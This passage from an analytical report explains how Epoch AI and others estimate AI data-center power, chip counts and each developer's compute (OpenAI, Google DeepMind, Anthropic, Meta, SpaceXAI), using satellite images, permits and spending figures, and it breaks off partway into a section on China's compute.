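Abilene is a good test of the formula because Crusoe has disclosed both the power and the number of chips. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Dividing by 2,090 watts per chip gives 49,300 chips. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reports that Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000, so the formula is off by less than 2%. At 2.53 H100e per chip, 50,000 chips equal about 127,000 H100e per building.

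The match is closer than an estimator should usually expect. Epoch AI based its estimate of IT overhead partly on Nvidia's reference design for the GB200, so the formula should work particularly well at a GB200 site.

Knowing a building's power also helps to interpret announcements. Crusoe's statement literally refers to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", and an NVL72 is a rack of 72 processors. Fifty thousand racks would need 7.5 GW, which is impossible for one building. Fifty thousand modules with two processors each would need 209 MW of IT power, twice what the building has, so Crusoe's figure is consistent with the building's power only if it counts single processors.

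At most sites the chip type is unknown, so Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mixture of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. This guess can affect the estimate of computing power more than the measurement of electrical power does. The first and third buildings at Omaha both have 79 MW, but Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100e for the first, which opened in 2024, and 111,000 for the third, which opened in 2026.

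The guesses are not always consistent. Epoch AI estimates that two Google buildings, one in Omaha and one in Council Bluffs, both opened on November 19, 2024, with 79 MW each. But it lists 48,000 H100e for the Omaha building and 68,000, about 40% more, for the one in Council Bluffs. It updated the two pages a month apart, so it may have changed its assumptions about Google's chips in between.

Epoch AI also has to avoid circular reasoning, because its counts of xAI's and Amazon's chips already draw on those companies' data centers. If it used those counts to estimate what is inside the same data centers, agreement between the two estimates would not be evidence that either is right. It therefore uses only the parts of the ownership data that don't depend on the sites.

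The largest sites have grown faster in compute than in power because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven.

### Dating the start of operations

Data centers open in stages, so an estimate for a given date depends on which buildings were running by then. Free satellite images show when workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame and finish the roof. Sharper images show when cooling units and generators arrive. The buildings can look finished for weeks or months before all the chips inside are in use.

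At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but fewer cars stood beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. On April 22 Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore put the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 in late May. Counting them in March would have doubled the estimate of the site's compute, from 255,000 to 509,000 H100e, two months too early. Epoch AI had no announcement to go on for Buildings 7 and 8, so it assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3. It estimates that they opened at the start of November, which brought the campus to 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100e.

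Vapor from cooling towers is more direct evidence that a building is in use. In January 2026, vapor was rising from four buildings at Google's site in New Albany, Ohio, which Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* cites as confirmation that all four were running. This method probably works best in winter, when vapor forms visible clouds, and it doesn't work for air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones instead, and thermal images from satellites could eventually serve the same purpose. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be enough to distinguish buildings and equipment.

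Satellite images are particularly useful for checking a company's claims about construction. In October 2024, the data-center developer Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site, so this was true. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Still, Khazna had first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, and by April it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

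### How accurate the site estimates are

Abilene also has the most evidence of any site about its total power. Epoch AI made six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from reported figures and others from its cooling and chip models. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy, which is 6% above the lowest estimate and 23% below the highest.

Companies' own statements about Abilene can look contradictory until they are divided by the number of buildings:

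| Source | Power | Buildings | Power per building | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, first phase | 200+ MW | 2 | 100+ MW | IT power |
| Crusoe, whole campus | 1.2 GW | 8 | 150 MW | Facility power |
| Turbine permits | 360 MW | 8 | 45 MW | Part of the supply |
| Oracle, September 2026 | 618 MW | 6 | 103 MW | IT power |

With a peak PUE of 1.4, 103 MW of IT power would mean 144 MW of facility power, close to Crusoe's 150 MW and Epoch AI's 147 MW. Oracle's figure is the strongest confirmation, because an executive gave it to investors after the buildings were in use. It may not be independent, though, because Crusoe had earlier reported the same IT power per building.

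At other sites, Epoch AI can compare its cooling model's estimates with a reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips. The estimates fall between 77% and 118% of those values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors at first, so this range shows how well the model fits known sites, which is easier than predicting the power of a new one.

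Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the error could be much larger. Depending on how hard the operator runs it, a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, however, Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

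For a typical site, Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. An estimate of 100 MW, for example, would mean an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

Some of these errors cancel when an estimator adds up many sites, as long as they are independent. But if the model overestimates one kind of cooling tower, it will do so at every site that uses it, and adding more sites won't cancel the error. Errors about the chips multiply errors in the power. If an estimator gets the power 20% too high and also mistakes a building's H100s for GB200s, which provide about 1.75 times as much compute per watt, the estimate of compute will be more than twice the true value.

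### Where the method fails

The worst known error came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin has rows of large fans that look like cooling towers from above. Epoch AI put them into its cooling-tower model and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers. Fairwater sends hot water through metal fins on both sides of the building, and 172 fans, each about 6 meters across, blow air over the fins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*.

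Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over dry metal, so a fan cools much less at Fairwater than it would in a cooling tower. The Omaha permit implies about 7.6 MW of cooling per fan. At that rate, Fairwater's 172 fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, or slightly more because they are larger, which is close to the mistaken result. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the site's working capacity at 369 MW of IT power. If all 172 fans serve that capacity, each cools only about 2 MW.

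Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its evidence for Fairwater, and relies on company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as images. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 but called its estimates for the site somewhat more speculative than others. The latest projection is 2.3 GW for 2028. The projected capacity has fallen by less than the difference between these figures, because the older one appears to be facility power and the newer one is IT power.

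Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The model based on cooling equipment doesn't cover these buildings, so estimators have to use generators, permits or company statements instead. This may help explain why Epoch AI's early count of Amazon's chips, which it based partly on the size of these buildings, was much too high. Epoch AI expects the design to become less common because newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

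Images taken during construction could help with buildings like these, because the foundations sometimes show where the rows of racks will stand, and an estimator can count them before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests this as a possible way to estimate capacity but gives no example of anyone testing it against a known number of racks.

None of these methods shows who will use the chips. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that an expansion next to the Abilene campus was planned for OpenAI and Oracle, but Microsoft eventually acquired it. Epoch AI projects that the expansion will hold 1.5 million H100e, almost as much as OpenAI had available in total at the end of 2025. Even with perfect images of the site, an estimator relying on an old announcement about its tenant would assign all of that computing power to the wrong developer.

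In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show what is inside a building, but maintains that they are valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then partly supports both views. Power estimates have been reasonably good where the cooling equipment is visible and correctly identified, but compute estimates still depend on knowing which chips the owner was buying, and images provide almost no help with that.

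### How much of the world's compute the site lists cover

Epoch AI's dataset has grown quickly since *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million H100e, about 15% of the world's total at the time. By September 2026 the dataset had 86 sites and 44% of the world's total, slightly below the 46% that Epoch AI estimated in December. The latest version lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. It also raises its figure for Colossus 2's power from 946 to 1,246 MW, making it the largest site in the world by power as well as by compute.

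Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the compute at the sites it tracks by the world's working stock of AI chips, which it estimates from suppliers' sales. The 90% interval for the December figure, 30% to 79%, is wide because both numbers are uncertain. The compute figure for each site depends on estimates of power and chip type, and the working stock depends on how long chips take to go into use after they are sold.

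Epoch AI chooses to leave out most data centers that opened before 2024 and to prioritize the largest sites. Many of the data centers it doesn't cover are probably smaller than 100 MW. These are harder to find because they attract less press coverage, and some occupy ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. Together they could still hold a large share of the world's AI chips.

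Most of the sites in Epoch AI's dataset are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the dataset more balanced, and it has studied some in China, including Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Where permits aren't public, estimators have little evidence until construction starts.

Adding up a company's known sites will usually underestimate its compute, because some sites are missing from the list. The gap varies by company. Nearly all of xAI's chips are in a few enormous buildings in the Memphis area, which are easy to find and measure. Google has been building data centers around the world for two decades and puts AI chips in many of them. Chip sales therefore give a better estimate of Google's total, while site lists are more useful for showing where and when it is adding capacity.

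## Estimating how much compute each developer uses

Satellite images and permits can show roughly how many chips a data center holds, but not which developer uses them. The most detailed public estimates for individual developers come from the model Epoch AI released in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Epoch AI starts from the electrical power available to them. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get their chips from a parent company, so Epoch AI starts from the parent's fleet and estimates the laboratory's share. SpaceXAI has most of its chips on two campuses near Memphis whose capacity is fairly well known.

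The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents (H100e):

| Developer | Starting point | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power it disclosed | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Power, as estimated by OpenAI | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
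| SpaceXAI | The Colossus campuses | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

The medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's working AI chips if chips go into use one quarter after their sale. OpenAI probably had the most, but DeepMind's interval is so wide that it could easily have been ahead. When Epoch AI announced the results on September 9, its figure for SpaceXAI was 615,000. The figure is now 635,000, probably because the model now allows for the possibility that some new chips were already running at the end of the year.

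### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's power figures come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026). The 1.9 GW for 2025 was still a projection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 50 MW, which is 25% of the 0.2 GW for 2023 but less than 3% of the 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI also measured the bars in OpenAI's chart, but their heights match the rounded labels, so the measurements are no more precise.

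A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is much more likely, partly because the technology industry usually quotes it and partly because OpenAI's fleet would otherwise be surprisingly small. The model therefore assumes facility power in only 10% of cases, where it divides the figure by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. Epoch AI also allows for mistakes in OpenAI's own total by letting true power range from 10% below to 20% above the reported figure. The resulting median is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

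The next step is to work out which chips used that power. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so it keeps its older chips while it adds new ones. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China at the time, after allowing for a delay before the chips went into use. The results show how much the mix changed:

| Year-end | Disclosed power | Estimated H100e | H100e per MW added that year |
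|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | – |
| 2024 | 600 MW | 386,000 | 710 |
| 2025 | 1,900 MW | 1,743,000 | 1,040 |

A megawatt of IT power runs 688 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide 1,211 H100e. The 2024 additions therefore look like H100s and H200s, while those of 2025 look like a mixture of these and the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's median mix at the end of 2025 had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which implies that Blackwell took up roughly two-thirds of the 1,300 MW that OpenAI added that year. The 2025 estimate is then easy to reproduce:

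867 MW × 1,211 + 433 MW × 688 + 386,000 = 1.73 million H100e

Deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use, affects this result by changing the mix of chips. Nvidia began selling Blackwell around the end of 2024. The longer its chips took to go into use, the fewer Blackwells OpenAI could have been running a year later. The total would fall to 1.62 million if Blackwell made up only half of the added power, and rise to 1.96 million if OpenAI had received only GB200s in 2025.

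OpenAI's mix of chips may also differ from Nvidia's average, since a customer with big new sites could have received more than its share of the latest ones. OpenAI has deals for chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom, but Epoch AI assumes none of these deals mattered much in 2025.

### Estimating from the cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, so an estimator first has to work out how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year:

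H100e = annual spending rate at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Spending grew 2.4-fold between the two years. If it grew smoothly at that pace throughout 2025, the rate in late December was about 1.5 times the year's average, or $24 billion a year. At $2 an hour, that would rent 1.4 million H100e, and at $1.50 it would rent 1.9 million. Epoch AI's median from this method is 1.64 million, which corresponds to about $1.70 an hour. Dividing the $16.3 billion by the same price gives only 1.1 million, which is the average fleet over the year rather than the fleet at the end of it.

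The price depends on when a customer signed and for how long. One-year rentals of an H100 cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis surveyed cloud prices on longer contracts and found $1.30 for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, or $1.30 per H100e. Developers seldom reveal their own prices, so Epoch AI has to allow a wide range. Its 90% interval is 1.14 million to 2.41 million from the cloud bill and 1.25 million to 2.19 million from power. The medians are close for 2025, but for 2024 the bill gives a higher figure, 506,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI directly disclosed its capacity for the end of each year.

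Suppliers' accounts sometimes contain clues about these bills. US companies often disclose how much of their revenue comes from their largest customers, typically those above 10%, without naming them. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue and another for 20%. Epoch AI identifies the first as Microsoft, long CoreWeave's dominant customer, and the second as OpenAI. If this is right, OpenAI was paying CoreWeave at a rate of about $1.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of its total cloud bill. Nvidia's remark about an "AI research and deployment company" is less useful for estimating OpenAI's compute, because Nvidia didn't say whether that company accounted for more than 10% of its revenue.

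### Anthropic: a rival's estimate and Amazon's campuses

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI may have wanted its competitor to look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The low end of the range also covers most of the risk that OpenAI's figure was for facility power.

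Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, so Epoch AI can't use Nvidia's sales mix to convert Anthropic's power to H100e. It assumes that Trainium2 chips took about 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt. It treats all other chips as one group with 977 H100e per megawatt, because Google's TPU fleet and Nvidia's recent chips are about equally efficient. This gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with about 540,000 from Trainium2 and 650,000 from other chips. An error in Trainium's share of the power would matter little, because raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the total by only 15%.

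Project Rainier, the group of data centers Amazon built for Anthropic, independently supports the Trainium part of the estimate. At the end of 2025, its Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Amazon's Mississippi data center had about 200,000 H100e more, and at least one industry analyst says it also serves Anthropic. Together, the two sites suggest 500,000 to 700,000 H100e for Anthropic. The model's figure would also give Anthropic about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed, which is reasonable for the chips' largest outside customer by far.

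There is much less evidence for the other 650,000 H100e. Anthropic certainly rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips, but the estimate of how many depends mostly on OpenAI's memo. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet unless its chips were much cheaper or much of its growth came late in the year. But 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, put Anthropic at about 2 GW at the start of 2026, which would be 1.7 million H100e at the efficiency Epoch AI assumes. 22V Research pieced its figures together from announced deals and warned that the timing could be imprecise.

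Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it estimates Anthropic's compute from its cloud spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year, and Epoch AI estimates that by December the company was spending at a rate of $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that rate comes to 209,000 H100e.

### Chips that are sold but not yet running

Estimates for the laboratories inside Google and Meta start from chips their parents have bought, so they need a direct correction for deployment lag.

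CoreWeave's installation times are among the little hard evidence on how long the lag lasts. They fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, but they exclude any time the chips spent with a server manufacturer before CoreWeave received them. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of one quarter.

The share of chips in use depends on how fast the fleet is growing:

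share installed = chips sold up to one lag ago ÷ chips sold up to now

If a company triples its fleet every year, 76% of its chips are running if new chips take one quarter to start running, and 58% if they take two. Because Google's fleet grew faster than Meta's in 2025 (about 3.7-fold compared with about 2.8-fold), Epoch AI estimates that a smaller share of Google's chips was running at the end of the year, 69% compared with Meta's 74%.

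Applying the same lag to every chip can cause an error even if that lag is typical. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go into use almost immediately. If the fleet triples every year, a uniform one-year lag would imply that 33% of its chips are running. The true share would be 56%, because chips from the past year make up most of the fleet and a third of them are already in use.

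Sales figures can also provide some evidence of long delays in installing chips. Customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply, but they have little reason to keep buying more than they can install. If Nvidia's sales stay strong for several quarters, its earlier chips have probably not been piling up in warehouses.

### Google DeepMind: dividing Google's fleet

For a laboratory inside a larger company, the calculation is:

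laboratory's compute = chips the parent owns × share installed × share given to the laboratory

Google owned about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the total was running and that DeepMind used 46% of the running capacity, which gives 1.58 million H100e. The estimates of what Google owned and how much was running come from sales records and installation times, but DeepMind's 46% share involves much more guesswork.

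Google's chief financial officer said that around half of its "ML compute" went to Google Cloud in 2025, but not whether that meant half of the chips, power or money. DeepMind uses some of each half. Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, while the other half includes DeepMind's research and the Gemini features in Google's consumer products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

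0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

The 35% depends on a comparison with Anthropic. One survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic first in sales of AI to businesses, followed by OpenAI and then Google. Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e to serve all its customers, so Google is unlikely to have needed more than that for its business customers. Google Cloud had perhaps two million in total.

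The best clue to the internal half is the "Alphabet-level activities" item in Alphabet's accounts, which consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for that work. Google's chips cost it much less per unit of compute, so DeepMind could well have had a million H100e or more for research alone, which would be over half of Google's internal compute. But the item also covers philanthropy, legal costs and staff, and nobody outside Google knows how much of it paid for chips.

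SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training, which presumably includes its other research, took about 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement. If half of the compute went to Cloud and 40% to DeepMind's research, only 10% would be left for consumer use of Gemini, search, advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 32% to 67% of Google's working chips. The evidence rules out a very small or very large share, but little more. Google has 3.4 million H100e running, so each percentage point equals 34,000 H100e. For 2024, Epoch AI widens the range to roughly 25% to 75% because it has no statement about Cloud to work from.

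### Meta: advertising or frontier AI

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. Nvidia had supplied 80% of this and AMD the rest. Epoch AI estimates that 1.7 million H100e (74%) were running, and that Meta Superintelligence Labs used 52% of those, or about 890,000. Rented chips bring the total to around a million.

Meta uses most of its other AI chips for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Its advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year, so even a slight improvement in these systems can justify a lot of compute. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes these systems. The core business also needs ordinary servers and buildings, so we can't infer from this that recommendation systems used most of the AI chips. If AI made up 70% of capital spending and the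 core business 51%, recommendation systems might get only 30% of the AI spending.

There is little evidence on how Meta splits its compute between its AI laboratory and other uses, and only two estimates exist for 2025. Commentators on a podcast remarked in passing that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributed roughly half of the compute Meta added that year to the laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg promised the laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but outsiders don't know whom he counts as a researcher. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80% and calls its choice "vibe-sy".

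The evidence for 2024 is slightly firmer because Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that year to train its frontier models. The cluster was around 15% of the AI compute Meta owned and a larger share of what was running, so the laboratory very likely had more than 20%. This evidence doesn't set an upper limit on the laboratory's share.

Meta also began signing cloud deals in 2025, with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius. Together they could eventually cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but little of this capacity was running by December. CoreWeave's accounts show that no customer other than Microsoft and OpenAI made up more than 10% of its revenue in early 2026, so Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, although Meta's contract is worth about $2.3 billion a year on average. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Meta's total cloud spending at the end of 2025 was about $1 billion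 a year, enough for some 90,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that it was zero.

### SpaceXAI: what the prospectus settles

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus removed most of the doubt about how many chips SpaceXAI could use. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, or 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. SpaceX gave the two campuses a combined capacity of about 1.0 GW. It later reported the same capacity for its entire AI fleet at the end of March 2026, so it can't have owned many AI chips elsewhere.

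The prospectus gives no capacity for the end of 2025, so it is somewhat uncertain which chips were running by then. Epoch AI estimates that a second phase of Colossus 2, with 110,000 more Blackwells, was online by April 2026. Its satellite-based model shows only the first phase online in January, but Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of the second was running on December 31. That possibility is the main reason the interval extends much further above the median than below it.

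Rented chips add a smaller uncertainty. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle in 2024 and may have kept renting them. SpaceX's spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" for AI rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but the company didn't say how much of this was rent, and it counts the social network X as part of its AI business. Epoch AI estimates 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for rented chips and small sites, which is less than a fifth of the total even at the top of the range.

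### Models that cloud companies serve

Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds and sell access to their customers. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounting to decide whether the chips used for this count toward that developer's total.

Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales, counts all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud company a share. Its cloud bill therefore includes this compute, and so does Epoch AI's estimate. Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on its cloud. Until 2026 OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue, and since a new agreement in April 2026 it has received none. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total.

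Epoch AI estimates cloud companies' sales of Anthropic's models from Anthropic's payments to those companies, which were reportedly $360 million in 2025. If the cloud companies kept 20% to 40% of the revenue, these sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses a figure of roughly $1 billion and concludes that serving the cloud companies' customers used about 10% of Anthropic's compute, because research and training used most of the rest.

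Anthropic's estimate of 1.19 million H100e includes chips that serve cloud companies' customers, but OpenAI's estimate of 1.74 million doesn't. Counting these chips the same way for both developers would widen the gap. Excluding them would lower Anthropic's total to about 1.1 million, while including them could raise OpenAI's to 2.2 million. The totals without these chips are better for comparing research capacity.

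### Spending and capacity in late 2026

Epoch AI has not published a formal estimate for the end of 2026, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have clearly grown fast. In court testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI paid the same price per H100e, its fleet would also triple, to more than 5 million H100e. Epoch AI expects somewhat faster growth because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. However, it reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year, which makes new contracts more expensive. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

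Anthropic's spending is now easier to follow because it has filed its own prospectus. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). In the third quarter it spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly five times as much as a year earlier (财经网, *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元*, 2026). That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

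Very little of this appears as capital expenditure. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Anthropic's spending has recently grown faster than the number of chips it uses, because it has been paying extra to get capacity quickly. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending went to short-term capacity, which cost much more than similar compute on multi-year contracts.

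Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how expensive renting capacity at short notice can be. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 860,000 H100e, three times the capacity of Colossus 1. The size of the Colossus 2 portion isn't public, but another SpaceX contract indicates the likely price. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, $1.25 billion a month would rent roughly 380,000 H100e, or Colossus 1 and another 100,000.

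The same price allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's whole fleet in the third quarter. At $4.50 an hour, the short-term spending would rent about 500,000 H100e. The remaining $4.9 billion would rent 1.1 million at $2 an hour, or 2.2 million at $1, which is about the hourly price Anthropic paid in 2025 if Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet is right. That puts the total between 1.6 million and 2.7 million H100e. Known additions support at least the lower part of that range, since Colossus 1 and new chips at Project Rainier would have increased Anthropic's fleet from 1.19 million at the end of 2025 to about 1.7 million by mid-2026.

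Chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google don't count toward SpaceXAI's total. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Colossus campuses in mid-2026, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI after the first Anthropic deal. Google's contract covers another 280,000. Anthropic then signed further agreements, and Forlini reports that its deals with SpaceX between May and October are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

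Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At $4.50 an hour per H100e, this would rent more than 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, so Anthropic could be using roughly as many of SpaceX's chips as SpaceXAI.

Anthropic's commitments suggest that its spending will keep rising. It has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing, and the total is nearly twice its annualized spending in the third quarter. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centers that partners will build and manage for it, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years, so its lease notes should become a better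 guide to its future capacity.

The SpaceX capacity is much less secure. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Several hundred thousand H100e could therefore move from Anthropic to SpaceXAI or another customer within a few months, with no change in chip sales or satellite images of Memphis.

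## Estimating compute in China

Outsiders have much less data for estimating Chinese developers' computing power. Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, doesn't publish how many it sells, and permits are harder to find than in the United States. Smugglers hide their sales, and cloud companies don't reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. All four major American providers refused to comment when the newsletter ChinaTalk asked (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters.

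Estimators fill the gaps with indictments, customs records, leaks and analysts' reports. Job postings also help a little. For example, Epoch AI found that the developer Moonshot was hiring someone to buy cloud computing, which suggests that Moonshot rents chips but doesn't show how many.

Official statistics on computing capacity are hard to convert to H100e. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives Inner Mongolia's capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. That would be 367,000 H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, but 183,000 if they counted 8-bit ones.

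ChinaTalk's total for China is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who started from the needs of Chinese models instead of the supply of chips reached nearly the same number. The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The figures below run to roughly the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Estimator |
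|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

ChinaTalk's own figure for smuggled chips is lower, at 452,000.

### Chips that Nvidia sold legally

Legal sales are the easiest to estimate, because almost all the revenue from the chips Nvidia designed for China came from Chinese customers. Nvidia sold nearly $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban. That is about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s.

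Nvidia never published separate sales figures for the A800 and H800, which it sold in China until October 2023. Epoch AI infers them from China's 19% share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at the time. It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of A100s before the first export rules. It estimates Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figure is higher, partly because it includes AMD's chips.

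The legal total could rise quickly if China starts to receive H200s. None had shipped by January 2026, although the US had granted licenses. In March, Jensen Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). 100,000 H200s would add as much compute as 670,000 H20s.

### Huawei and Cambricon

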